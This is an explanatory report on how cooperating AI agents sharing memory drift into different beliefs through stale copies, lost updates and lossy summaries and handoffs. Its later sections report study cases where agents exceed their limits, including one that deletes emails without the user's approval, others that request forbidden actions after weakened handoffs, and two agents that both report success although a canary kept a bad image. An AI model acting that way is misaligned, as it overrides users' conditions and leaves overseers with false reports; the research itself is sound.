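# Detecting silent belief divergence among cooperating AI agents with shared memory

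## What it means for agents with shared memory to hold different beliefs

A multi-agent language-model system is a group of AI agents that divide a task and coordinate mostly by reading and writing text. Developers build such systems to write software, investigate questions, place orders and answer customers. The agents share files, databases and notes, but people seldom compare what each agent is relying on at a given moment. Two agents can therefore act on different versions of the same fact, such as the current refund limit, without the system reporting an error. Engineers of databases and multiprocessor computers have dealt with a related problem for decades, and much of their vocabulary applies here.

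### How the agents share information

Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". On each pass through the loop, the model receives text and produces either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as opening a file or issuing a payment. The surrounding software runs the tool, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. The text the model receives on each pass is its context window.

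The context window is limited in size, and models recall details less accurately as it fills. Anthropic describes several ways to work within these limits. An agent can write private notes to a file and read them back later. The software can compress a long history into a summary and restart the agent with that summary. A lead agent can also pass a task to a sub-agent, which may use tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and return a summary of one or two thousand.

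Information outside the context window has no effect on the model until something brings it in. Google's Agent Development Kit, a framework for building agents, makes this separation explicit by keeping a durable log of the whole session and rebuilding the model's "working context" from selected parts of it for every call (Lin, 2025, *Architecting efficient context-aware multi-agent framework for production*). When one agent transfers control to another, a setting determines whether the receiver gets the sender's full working context or only a freshly written prompt.

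Teams of agents also have stores that several members can use. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a team with a lead and teammates, a common task list, and a mailbox for each agent. Each teammate has its own context window and does not receive the lead's conversation history when the lead launches it. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a longer-lived store, a directory of text files that many sessions can attach with either read-only or write access. Every change to the store creates a permanent new version. In this report, "shared memory" covers all such stores, and a "record" is one stored item with its content and version.

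Yu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective*, distinguish two designs. With shared memory, all agents use one pool, such as a document database. This makes information easy to reuse, but without coordination the agents overwrite each other's entries or read outdated information. With distributed memory, each agent owns a local store and synchronises selected parts of it. This scales better, but the stores can come to hold different information. They think most real systems fall between the two designs. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes current frameworks as sharing either everything or nothing.

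The two accounts may differ mainly in what they count as memory. According to Anthropic's documentation for its hosted agents, all agents in a session share one file system, but each keeps an isolated conversation history. Memory in such a system is fully shared if it means the files, but distributed if it means the context windows, and each agent's model works from what is in its context window.

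### A refund of 80

Suppose a shop uses three agents to handle refunds. A policy agent stores the record "refund limit 100". A summarising agent reads it and writes a second record for the others, "refunds up to 100 are allowed". The shop's management then lowers the limit, and the policy agent replaces the first record with "refund limit 50", but nobody updates the summary. When a customer asks for a refund of 80, the approving agent has both the new limit and the old summary in its context window.

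The right answer is no, even though the store is undamaged, every read returned exactly what it contained, and neither record has a newer version.

The error would be harder to notice if the approving agent had read the limit before the change. Its context window would then contain "refund limit 100" and "refunds up to 100 are allowed", which are consistent, so the agent would see no contradiction.

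### Four states that can differ

The example contains four separate states, and a mismatch can arise between any of them and the next.

| State | In the refund example |
|---|---|
| The world | Management allows refunds up to 50 |
| The stored record | "Refund limit 50", and separately "refunds up to 100 are allowed" |
| The copy in an agent's context | The text as it stood when the approving agent read it |
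| The agent's conclusion | 80 is allowed, or 80 is too much |

A record can be wrong about the world from the moment an agent writes it. *Belief Memory* (2026) attributes part of this problem to how existing memory systems store observations. An agent's observations are only partial evidence, but these systems record them as definite conclusions, without the uncertainty. A policy agent that reads "we are considering 50" in an email might store "refund limit 50", and no later reader could tell from the record that the limit was still undecided.

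The copy can also fall behind the record. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) treats a tool result as a snapshot. It defines an observation *o* of a resource *R* as stale at a later step *j* if *o* is still in the agent's context but differs from what reading *R* at step *j* would return. (A definition by version is slightly stricter. If the limit went from 100 to 50 and back to 100, an early copy would have the right content but come from a replaced version.) In one of the paper's demonstrations, which is nearly the refund case in reverse, an agent read that a shop gave free shipping on orders of 100 or more. Someone then lowered the threshold to 50 without the agent seeing the change. When asked about an order of 60, the agent said the order did not qualify.

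Liu and colleagues then built 40 question-answering tasks in which the software planted a false fact in a document, let the agent read it, and immediately restored the original. Without this interference, all three models they tested answered all 40 correctly. When the software interfered and the agents had no help noticing the change, Claude Sonnet 5 got 20 right, GLM 5.2 got 15 and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 24, even though the agents had a tool for rereading the files. Because the experiment forced a change in every task, the scores measure how often an agent recovers from a stale copy, not how often copies go stale in ordinary work.

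Finally, an agent can have the right text in its context window and still draw a different conclusion from it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Memory*, describe a procurement agent that receives notice that an approval has been revoked but completes the order anyway. The order succeeds, and the stored approval is correct. They also examined 398 pairs of runs in which one run met a duty and the other violated it. They removed one kind of evidence from each pair, such as whether a message had reached its recipient or which action had relied on it. In 328 pairs (82%), the remaining records of the two runs were identical. This shows that correct stored contents may not be enough to determine how an agent used them. Because the researchers chose what to remove, the 82% is not an estimate of how often real logs lack the evidence to distinguish such runs.

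The approving agent is vulnerable to this last mismatch because the summary is easier to act on than the limit alone. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that stale memory can override a fresh observation because nothing marks the memory as expired. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) describes an agent that has the latest requirement, a cancellation, but still ships the order because it follows a plan that another agent derived from the previous requirement.

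### Belief and belief divergence

Unlike a database, a language model has no field where anyone with access can look up what it takes the refund limit to be. According to *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), models encode truth, intent and instructions as overlapping features across the network, and a small change in the context can redirect the output without any explicit change of belief that an observer could track.

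The workable alternative is to define belief by behaviour. In this operational sense, an agent believes what it treats as true in its answers and decisions, given its present context. The approving agent believes that the limit is 100 if it approves 80, would approve 95 and would refuse 110. This definition makes no claim about inner experience. It resembles the philosophical view called dispositionalism. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's version, on which believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that thing were true.

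Whether this describes language models well is partly an empirical question. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a single underlying belief state could account for a model's various outputs. This description was not always useful for early models, but highly capable models were coherent enough for it to predict their behaviour well. The paper claims only that the description predicts behaviour, so a sceptic about machine belief could accept the finding in full.

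It can be hard to identify what an agent believes, though. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that models readily assert one thing and then its opposite, and that when a model only converses, it is unclear which assertion should count as its belief. Beliefs are easier to identify in agents with tools, since paying out the 80 shows which limit the agent used for that decision. But the same agent might correctly state the limit as 50 when asked a minute later. The question has changed its context, and the agent may have no stable belief about the limit. The definition therefore ties belief to the present context.

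Belief divergence occurs when two agents' beliefs about the same matter differ in a way that would change a decision. Suppose the policy agent treats 50 as the refund limit and the approving agent treats 100 as the limit. Both would grant a refund of 30 and refuse one of 120. They would disagree only on requests above 50 and up to 100, so a week of smaller requests would not reveal the divergence.

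Yi and Song (2026), in *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents*, tried to put a number on such differences. They kept the task and the model fixed and varied the harness, the software that determines what the model sees of its environment. One harness might show that a command had failed, for example, while another blocked the command and reported the block. They asked the model under each harness to report its view of the task's state, the type of failure, the constraints, some numeric forecasts and the best next action. They then scored the distance between the two reports on each of these five components and took a weighted average:

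D = w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + … + w₅D₅, where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1.

The reports differed substantially, often in ways that final success on the task did not reveal. Larger gaps in the reported state, failures and forecasts were associated with larger differences in later actions, though this does not show that the gaps caused those differences. The beliefs measured were forecasts that the model gave on request. The score also counts differences that no decision depends on, so it measures something broader than belief divergence as defined above. Even with these limits, the design shows something important for teams, which is that the same model, on the same task, can form different beliefs because it received different evidence.

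### Silent, harmful and useful differences

A divergence is silent if it raises no error, warning or visible disagreement. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem*, reports watching two Claude Code instances each create a database migration (a file that changes a database's structure) with the number 267. The contents differed, and the second file overwrote the first without warning, which is a typical concurrency error. Software does catch some failures, such as when Claude Code's agent teams return an error to the sender if the program cannot write a message to the recipient's mailbox. But a successful write shows only that the message is in the mailbox file.

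In the refund example, the divergence becomes visible if the approving agent replies that the two texts conflict and asks which one applies. If the agent instead approves the 80 without comment, the shop pays the refund and the divergence stays silent.

Many differences between agents are useful. Anthropic suggests assigning security, performance and test coverage to three separate reviewers of the same code. For a bug with an unclear cause, it suggests having five agents pursue competing hypotheses and try to disprove each other, because a single agent tends to find one plausible explanation and stop looking. The reviewers are answering different questions, so they do not diverge in the sense defined above. The five investigators do diverge about the cause of the bug, but they disagree openly, and the team can settle the question before anyone changes the code. In the shop, one agent could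 argue that a limit of 50 drives customers away while another defended the limit. This would be harmless as long as both believed that 50 was the current limit.

An old version can be the right one to use. An agent auditing last month's refunds needs the limit of 100, and the shop might honour that limit for claims that customers filed before the change. *Beyond Corrected Memory* does not count historical references, or old versions that the task rules permit, as stale use, and it does not require global agreement among agents. An undeclared difference about what applies to the current case causes harm once a decision depends on it. The harm is worst when the decision leads to an external action such as a payment or an email, because correcting the record afterwards does not undo the action.

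### The analogy with computer memory

In their position paper, Yu, Ni and colleagues treat this as a computer architecture problem. A processor keeps copies of frequently used data in a small, fast cache and the full data in a larger, slower main memory. The paper maps agents onto similar layers, with an input and output layer, a cache layer for compressed context and recent tool results, and a memory layer for full histories and databases. In these terms, the approving agent's early copy of "refund limit 100" is an outdated cache entry. Hardware designers control such cases with consistency models, which are rules about when and in what order one processor's writes become visible to the others.

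For agents, the paper describes two sets of rules that a system needs. The first covers when one agent's writes become visible and in what order, much as in hardware. The second covers what an agent should do when the records it reads conflict. The paper describes both problems as harder than their hardware counterparts and states that nobody had yet formally defined consistency for multi-agent memory. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) has since provided a formal model of visibility and ordering, in which each agent reads some cells of a shared memory, generates its output and then commits its writes in one step.

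Meiklejohn compares agents with shared memory to replicated databases, which keep copies of the same data on several machines and have long had methods for detecting when two copies have changed independently. He leaves open how much of this applies to agents, since "LLM agents aren't database replicas".

Both comparisons are imperfect because an agent has to interpret the sentences it reads, while a processor does not interpret values. If a cache holds 100 and main memory holds 50, reloading the value completes the repair, and comparing 80 with 50 can then give only one result. The longer version of the position paper's argument, on the blog Computer Architecture Today, lists what changes with agents: the stored state may be a plan or a summary, a write may be speculative or wrong, and conflicts are contradictions in meaning. The approving agent could have up-to-date copies of both "refund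 limit 50" and "refunds up to 100 are allowed", read them as one policy under which amounts above 50 only need an approver, and pay out the 80.

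## How concurrent reading and writing leaves agents with different versions

An approving agent that reads the refund limit and pays out a minute later relies on the limit not changing in between. Other agents can write to the store during that minute, and the payment doesn't record which version of the limit the agent used. Database transactions run the same risk, but they usually finish in milliseconds, which leaves much less time for a conflicting write.

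### Reading, generating and writing

Sajjad Khan's *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* divides an agent's step into three phases. In the read phase, the agent copies the list of tools available to it and the values of some records, which form its read set. In the generation phase, the model works out what to write and which tools to call. In the write phase, all the agent's changes to the store take effect at once. A log gains one entry for each completed step, and its length serves as a clock, so time 2 means two steps have finished.

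The proposed model does not copy any particular product. It has a single store, and it treats a language model's output as depending only on its input, which real language models do not guarantee. The all-at-once write does not cover emails and payments, since an agent can send them partway through a step.

In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that an agent's transaction lasts seconds to minutes, most of it spent on generation. When only a few milliseconds pass between a transaction's read and its write, a database can protect that gap by locking the rows the transaction has read. If an agent held such a lock while it generated, other agents that needed those rows would have to wait.

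A rough calculation shows how much the length of the window matters. Suppose other agents change a record at random moments, once an hour on average. The chance of a change during a window of *w* seconds is 1 − e^(−*w*/3600), which is about one in 700,000 for five milliseconds and 1.7% for one minute. If the agent has read 50 such records, the chance that at least one changes within the minute is about 57%. Agents read widely; Lyu and colleagues observe that they search entire code repositories and fetch surrounding material in case it is useful.

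### Two agents that both reported success

Lyu and colleagues recorded an example on a running cluster managed by Kubernetes, software that runs and supervises programs across machines. A faulty release had left three services on a bad software image, and a repair agent had to find and fix them. Another agent had to prepare a canary, a trial copy of one of these services that would later take a small share of live traffic.

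The repair agent listed the services and found the three bad ones. At 4.5 seconds the canary agent read the service's image, which was still bad, and at 6.1 seconds it created the canary from that image. At 8.2 seconds the repair agent fixed the three services it had found. Both agents reported success, but the canary kept the bad image. The repair agent's closing check listed the canary, but the agent judged it outside the incident.

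If either agent had finished before the other began, the canary would have ended up with the good image. The agents never wrote to the same object, so the common precaution of giving each agent its own files to edit would not have helped.

Lyu and colleagues built ten pairs of tasks that conflict in similar ways. Without coordination, the agents reached an acceptable result in 13 of 100 trials. Because the researchers chose the pairs to conflict, this result does not show how often ordinary tasks conflict.

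### Lost updates and stale generation

In a lost update, a later write unintentionally erases an earlier one. Suppose two agents read the shop's list of open complaints, which contains A and B. One agent adds C and saves the list as A, B, C. The other, still working from its original copy, adds D and saves the list as A, B, D. Complaint C is now missing from the shared memory, but the agent that added it still has a successful write in its context and may tell the customer that the complaint is on file.

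Khan's term for the refund case is stale generation. The formal condition involves two completed steps, *i* and *j*, by different agents, and a record *c* that *i* read and *j* wrote. Stale generation has occurred if

read_time(*i*) < write_time(*j*) < write_time(*i*), and value_read(*i*, *c*) ≠ value_written(*j*, *c*).

The inequalities place *j*'s write after *i*'s read but before *i*'s own write, so the record changed while *i* was still in progress. The condition on values leaves out cases where *j* merely saved the same content again. In the shop, *i* is the approval and *j* is the change of limit:

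| Log time | Event | Stored limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The approving agent reads the limit, 100, and starts generating | 100 |
| 1 | The policy agent writes 50 | 50 |
| 2 | The approving agent writes "refund of 80 approved" | 50 |

This example meets the condition because the limit changed from 100 to 50 at time 1, after the approving agent read it at time 0 and before the agent approved at time 2. Guaranteeing that every read returns the store's current contents would not prevent the error, since the agent's read was accurate at time 0. The condition can also hold when the outcome is fine, as it would if the limit had returned to 100 before the approval.

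The Kubernetes trace shows another limit of the definition. If the list of services counts as a record, the repair agent's step meets the condition, because the canary appeared after that agent listed the services and before it made its repairs. The canary agent's step does not meet it, because that agent created the canary 2.1 seconds before anyone changed the image. The canary went out of date afterwards, as did the shop's summary "refunds up to 100 are allowed".

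Teams of agents that coordinate by message have the same problem. In *Position*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a case where one agent broadcasts a plan, a second agent sends a correction, and a third starts on the original plan before the correction arrives. They count a mailbox as shared state because other agents can write to it.

### Causal cascades, split views and tool errors

A causal cascade begins when someone withdraws a write that another agent has already relied on. Suppose the policy agent records a holiday limit of 150 and the summarising agent turns this into "refunds up to 150 are allowed in December". Management then cancels the offer and the policy agent withdraws its record, but the summary remains. Khan defines a step's predecessors as the steps whose writes it relied on, directly or through other steps. A causal cascade error is present if a step that still stands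 has a withdrawn predecessor.

The more often agents reverse their decisions, the more often this can happen. Khan ran 200 sessions on each of three models, with a planner, an executor and a supervisor that could retract the plan. The supervisor retracted none of the plans with Claude Haiku 4.5, 15.5% with GPT-4o mini and 44.5% with Llama 3.2. In all 120 sessions where the supervisor retracted the plan, the executor's result remained unless the software withdrew it too.

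A split view can occur only when a store keeps copies of its data in more than one place. For example, the policy agent lowers the limit from 100 to 50 in the main copy. The approving agent then reads a secondary copy that the change has not yet reached and gets 100, while the policy agent reads 50 from the main copy. The value is already out of date when the approving agent receives it, so acting on it sooner would not help. This cannot happen in a store with a single copy, so Khan analyses it in a separate model with several copies.

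The catalogue also includes two errors that concern tools. In the phantom-tool error, an agent plans to use a tool that someone removes before the agent's step completes. In tool-effect reordering, the effects of several calls happen in a different order from the one the agent chose. (A system can prevent these errors one after another, at increasing cost.)

Khan found that tool calls can take effect out of order in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. If a model requests several tool calls in one turn, LangGraph's standard component starts them together, and the fastest takes effect first. On a five-step job that set up a database and then sent live traffic to it, GPT-4o mini's calls took effect out of order in 22 of 30 turns. Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided the problem by requesting one call at a time. The rates mean little because the tools' delays were simulated. More importantly,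 the conversation history listed the results in the intended order every time. An agent that checked its own history would conclude that the database had existed before the traffic arrived, even if the traffic came first.

### Updates lost in deployed software

The best-documented case from real software is a lost update in deer-flow, ByteDance's agent application. In May 2026, someone reported that its to-do list was visible while the agents worked but disappeared when the run finished.

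deer-flow uses LangGraph, in which the parts of a program share named fields. A developer can give a field a merge function, which combines old and new values. Without one, the latest write replaces the existing value. The schema on deer-flow's *thread state* documentation page has merge functions for artifacts and viewed images but none for to-dos. According to the project's regression test, a later component replaced the to-do list with an empty value.

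Khan reproduced the loss with two to-dos. Both disappeared without an error, and both were kept once the field had deer-flow's merge function. In the project itself, that fix conflicted with another component that declared the same field with a different type, and reverting the fix brought the bug back. Khan does not classify the case as stale generation. The component that wrote the empty value ran after the one that had filled the list, so agents can lose each other's work this way even when they take turns.

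LangGraph raises an error if two components write in the same round to a field that has no merge function. Khan found that error message in the issues or pull requests of 34 outside projects. Silent losses like deer-flow's produce no message to search for, so nobody can count them this way.

Letta, a system whose agents can share blocks of memory, lost more in a deliberate test. Khan had four agents add their next steps to a shared plan at the same time. Over six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions disappeared, so an average of one per round survived. Letta's documentation warns of such losses and recommends that agents write in separate sections.

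Khan argues that Letta is safe from stale generation between agents because it puts the current memory block into each agent's context before every generation. This makes stale generation less likely but may not prevent it entirely, since another agent can still write to the block while the model is generating. It also updates only the memory blocks, so text that an agent has read from a file can stay in its context unchanged, as it did in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

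### How often stale generation occurs

Khan measured rates of stale generation from 0% to 100%, depending almost entirely on how the agents share data. Three of the workloads were designed to exercise the detector, and each ran for 100 GPT-4o sessions. In one, an editor and a reviewer both had to read a document before either could write, which made stale generation certain, and it occurred in every session. In another, an executor worked strictly after a planner, and it occurred once. In the third, a three-agent pipeline for support tickets, it occurred in 35 sessions. Khan presents these rates as a check on the detector, not as estimates of how common the error is.

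Khan also tested six scenarios that follow public examples for LangGraph and AutoGen, another agent framework, and were not designed to cause errors. In five, the agents used tools but shared no record that changed, and none of the 500 runs showed stale generation. In the sixth, a planner, an executor and a monitor shared a workspace with fields for the task, progress and notes. Stale generation appeared in 90 of 100 runs of this scenario, and in 89 of those it occurred between different agents. Khan accepts that this contrast follows largely from the definition, since an agent cannot hold an outdated copy of a record that never changes. Still, the result shows that a fairly ordinary shared workspace is enough to produce the error, at least with GPT-4o and agents that take turns in a fixed order.

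Khan also analyzed traces collected by other people, using the corpus behind MAST, a taxonomy of 14 types of multi-agent failure in three categories. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed MAST by studying seven frameworks on more than 200 tasks. Khan's software could parse 600 of the 1,242 traces in the public file (48%) and found no stale generation in them. If those 600 were a random sample, the true rate would be below about 0.6% with 95% confidence.

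But the 600 are not a random sample. Of the 642 traces that Khan's software could not parse, 584 came from a single framework, AG2. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) also leaves out AG2's traces, because 95% of them do not show where one agent stops speaking and another starts. Khan suspects that the missing systems mostly pass messages and would rarely show the error, but has not checked this. Only a small fraction of the parsed traces had an agent reading a shared record before another agent changed it. The zero is therefore weak evidence about teams built around a shared workspace.

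Khan also examined 16 common team structures to see whether one agent could read a field in the same round as another wrote to it. Six allow this:

- hierarchical teams
- collaboration
- swarms
- blackboards, where all agents read and write a common board
- competing agents that must reach a consensus
- map-reduce without a merge function, where agents work on parts of a job in parallel and then combine the results

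The other ten designs rule out stale generation with separate fields, merge functions or strict turns. When Khan ran the six that allow it with their agents working concurrently, each produced stale generation in 20 of 20 runs on all three models tested, while the other ten never did. Six in sixteen is a count of designs, so it does not imply that the same share of deployed teams have the problem. The details of a design also matter, since one of the five scenarios without shared records, a hierarchical team, had no stale generation in 100 runs.

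### Higher figures attributed to MAST

Some papers give the impression that consistency errors are far more common. Yang and colleagues attribute "inter-agent misalignment", which makes up 36.9% of failures in MAST, to stale reads and inconsistent state. Lyu and colleagues cite the same category, which they put at "more than a third of all failures", as evidence that concurrency failures are well documented.

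The 36.9% figure covers MAST's whole category of inter-agent misalignment. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares of the three categories as 41.77% for specification issues, 36.94% for inter-agent misalignment and 21.30% for task verification. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) and *LumiMAS* (2025) between them list the failures that count as misalignment: restarting the conversation, not asking for clarification, drifting off the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, and acting against one's own reasoning. None of these is a stale read, though a stale read could cause some of them, since an agent with an old copy may look as if it is ignoring another agent. MAST's labels do not record whether a stale read was the cause, so 36.9% cannot serve as an estimate of stale reads.

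Yang and colleagues similarly attribute two failures in *Silo-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents have to pool their data, to concurrency. They attribute "premature submission" (37.2%) to missing synchronisation and "consensus failure" (29.9%) to concurrent conflicting states. *Silo-Bench* defines premature submission as answering before hearing from enough other agents, and consensus failure as agents submitting different answers. Calling premature submission a concurrency problem is defensible, because making every agent wait would prevent it. But both failures can occur without anyone changing a record that an agent has read.

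### When an old version changes a decision

Even a correct count of stale generation overstates the harm. In one of the shared-workspace runs, the executor read the task "Plan and execute the organization of a digital file storage system". The planner then changed the opening words to "Continue executing". This meets the formal condition for stale generation because the texts differ, but the executor would probably have done the same thing if it had read the new version.

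Khan tested whether such differences change a model's decisions by giving it the same context twice, once with the old value and once with the new one. In a controlled task, the model assigned a support ticket one of three priorities. Its decision changed in 150 of 200 cases (75%). It almost always changed when the two values fell on opposite sides of a boundary between priorities, and did not change when they were adjacent values on the same side.

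A second test used mismatches from the editor-reviewer and support-ticket sessions described above, with the agents' original instructions:

| Role | What the agent had to do | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Assess the shared document | 43 of 43 |
| Engineer | Resolve a ticket, given its text and priority | 18 of 33 |
| Editor | Write a definition | 0 of 100 |

The reviewer's whole task depended on the document. The engineer could often work from the ticket's text without the priority, and the editor's definition did not depend on what it had read. So only 43 of the 143 mismatches (30%) in the editor-reviewer sessions affected a decision. Mismatches would presumably affect an editor's decisions much more if it had to revise an existing text.

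In all these role-based cases, the outdated copy was an empty record that the agent had read before anyone filled it in. Only the controlled task compared two filled-in values, so it is closer to the example of a limit of 100 that should be 50. Khan used a language model to classify whether free-text answers expressed different decisions. A human coder classified 60 of the cases without seeing the model's results and matched them on 59.

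Agents can have different versions of an entry and still hold the same beliefs. If the policy agent rewords "refund limit 50" as "maximum refund: 50", the approving agent's copy is one version behind, but the two agents would decide every request in the same way. If the policy agent instead changes the limit from 100 to 50, their beliefs diverge, because the approving agent's copy still gives the limit as 100. Software that compares version numbers raises the same alarm in both cases.

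Khan suggests that each alarm include an estimate, based on the agent's role, of how likely the decision is to change. A system could then interrupt the reviewer and leave the editor alone. Role would not be enough for the agent that approves refunds, because the same outdated limit is harmless for a refund of 30 but leads to the wrong decision for one of 80.

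## How summaries and handoffs change what is passed on

Suppose the shop's agents take strict turns, so that no agent writes while another is generating and no copy is out of date. The policy agent writes a record, the summarising agent reads it and writes a summary, and then the approving agent starts work. The policy agent and the approving agent can still end up with different beliefs, because the approving agent reads only the summary.

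Suppose the record is: "Refund limit 50. A manager must approve anything higher before we pay. The limit is for staff, so do not quote it to customers." A summary can differ from it in at least four ways.

| Change | What the summary contains | What the approving agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The limit and the ban on quoting it | Refuse a refund of 80 without asking a manager |
| Weakening of a rule | "Manager approval above 50 is a formality" | Pay the 80 |
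| Addition of an unsupported rule | "A manager must approve every refund" | Hold up a refund of 30 |
| Separation of a fact from its conditions | The limit and the approval rule, without the ban | Tell a customer the limit |

Developers accept these risks because keeping full histories is expensive. *SUMONE* (2026) compares agents that kept their whole history with agents that summarised it themselves. In one setting, summarising cut the cost per query from $0.170 to $0.044, and accuracy fell from 52% to 44%. In another, the cost fell from $0.286 to $0.082, and accuracy fell from 63% to 56%.

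*Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the prompt that OpenAI's coding agent Codex uses for compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. The model is instructed to concisely report progress, key decisions, constraints, user preferences and remaining steps. These are sensible instructions for a handoff, but the model still has to judge which constraints are important enough to keep.

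### Omission

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to suggest emails for deletion and adds, "Don't act until I tell you to." The agent complies at first. Compaction then drops this condition, leaving only the task of deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user tells the agent to continue, it deletes ten emails without approval. On one of the paper's test sets, summaries kept such side constraints at most 28.6% of the time.

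Software can also cut a fact from a summary automatically, without anyone judging it unimportant. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) tracks a line about a user's favourite skincare brand through a summary that a model rewrote after every session. The line was 40% of the way through the text at session 8 and 93% of the way through by session 30. Each of the next five rewrites exceeded the word limit, so the software cut off the end, and the line was lost.

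### What a chain of notes loses

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) studied knowledge that agents have to work out for themselves, whereas in both of the earlier cases someone had told the agent the missing information. The experiment used 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and the agent has to discover that two of the lamps display the settings the dials need. Each attempt, called a "life", earns up to five marks. The layout and starting values change with each new life, so knowing the rules helps the agent but remembering a route does not.

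For every world, a designer's note states all the rules in at most 300 characters. Each of the six models averaged at least 4.6 marks with the note and no more than about 2.2 with no information, so the models can act on rules stated this briefly.

Liu then compared one agent that played eight lives and kept its whole history with a chain of eight agents that played one life each. Each agent in the chain received only a 300-character note from its predecessor, and wrote the next note from that note and its own life. All six models did worse in the chain. Over the last four lives, the chain lost between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its history. The chain's eighth life was about as good as the single agent's fourth for four of the models, and matched life 2.5 or 3 for the other two.

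The chain differs from the single agent in three ways at once: the agent changes, the past must fit into 300 characters, and each note builds on an earlier one. Two more conditions separate these effects. In the "record relay", a new agent plays each life but receives the complete record of earlier screens and actions. In the "compaction relay", each new agent again plays from a 300-character note, but the writer of that note can read the complete record first.

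Let *M* be the average score of the single agent with its memory, *F* that of the record relay, *C* that of the compaction relay and *R* that of the ordinary chain. The loss then splits exactly:

*M* − *R* = (*M* − *F*) + (*F* − *C*) + (*C* − *R*)

*M* − *F* is the loss from changing agent, since the full record is available in both conditions. *F* − *C* is the loss from compressing that record once. *C* − *R* is the loss from compressing repeatedly, since the length limit is the same and only the writer's sources differ. Liu ran all four conditions on three models, testing each model on the ten worlds where its loss was largest.

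| Model | Changing agent | Compressing once | Compressing repeatedly | Total loss in marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 2.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 2.03 |

Changing agents caused no clear loss, and with GPT-6 Astra the new agents did slightly better than the one that had been present throughout. Writing each note from the full record recovered 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra and 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol. It recovered only 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, for which a single compression caused about as much of the loss as repeating it did.

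The 82% is a share of the net loss, after subtracting the gain from changing agent. Repetition accounts for 60% of the two losses from compression alone. Because the worlds were chosen for having the largest measured losses, they may include some where the chain was merely unlucky, which would make any alternative look better than it is. On all 56 worlds, the compaction relay recovered 0.39 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 0.64 marks of loss, or 61%, which is probably a better guide to its usual benefit.

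Liu's explanation is that a note carries conclusions. If a rule takes several lives to work out, the early agents have only puzzling observations, which they leave out of their notes because they don't know they matter. A later agent then can't combine them with its own. The results fit this account well. The loss was 0.03 marks in worlds that GPT-6.1 Sol solved within two lives, and 1.01 in worlds that it solved after the fourth life or never solved.

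The notes themselves show a similar pattern. When GPT-6.1 Sol's note stated a fact correctly, the next note kept it 89% of the time, but a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. The next note kept a wrong statement 60% of the time and corrected it only 16% of the time. Only about 6% of facts in the later notes were stated wrongly, but a team that relies on such a chain of notes would have trouble removing an error.

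Changing the instructions to the writer made little difference. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1.65 marks on its ten worst worlds with the ordinary request, 1.98 when asked to revise the inherited note, and 1.57 when asked to keep a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and open. Allowing longer notes, of 1,500 characters, helped much more and raised the average to 3.83.

The worlds are synthetic, and Liu does not claim that losses of this size occur in ordinary work. But agent teams often have a similar structure. A lead agent that keeps its history may have worked out a rule that an agent at the end of a chain of notes has never seen. The two will then decide differently, even though neither has an outdated copy.

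### Weakening of a rule

A summary can mention a requirement but make it sound optional. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to send a vendor a document before a deadline. A reviewing agent correctly finds that the document lacks a required security approval. The handoff mentions the missing approval but calls it a formality that should not delay the document. The agent that receives the handoff acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the document anyway.

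The study covers 1,296 such episodes on six model configurations. In every episode, the reviewer had identified the obstacle correctly and the permissions stayed the same. Sun and colleagues varied only the handoff. They counted a rule as deactivated if the handoff dropped it, softened it or lost the details needed to act on it.

| How the handoff treated the rule | Rule deactivated | Forbidden action requested |
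|---|---|---|
| Copied it across directly | 0% | 0% |
| Left the approval for a later agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summarised it over several stages | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Summarised it while preserving a fixed schema | 27.8% | 0% |

Repeated summarising damaged more handoffs than passing on responsibility did, but led to about half as many forbidden actions. An agent's safe behaviour is therefore a poor measure of whether its handoff was sound.

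Sun and colleagues tested this by reusing 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged. Agents that received them unchanged requested the forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. The researchers then restored the full description of the obstacle: that work must stop, what is missing, who can approve it and what to do in the meantime. Forbidden requests fell to zero, and the share of runs in which the agent recognised the obstacle rose from 6.2% to 99.2%. Telling the agent to check for authorisation worked almost as well, with forbidden requests in 1.6% of runs. But 95.3% of the handoffs still had a deactivated rule, so another agent that read the same handoff without that instruction could still request the forbidden action.

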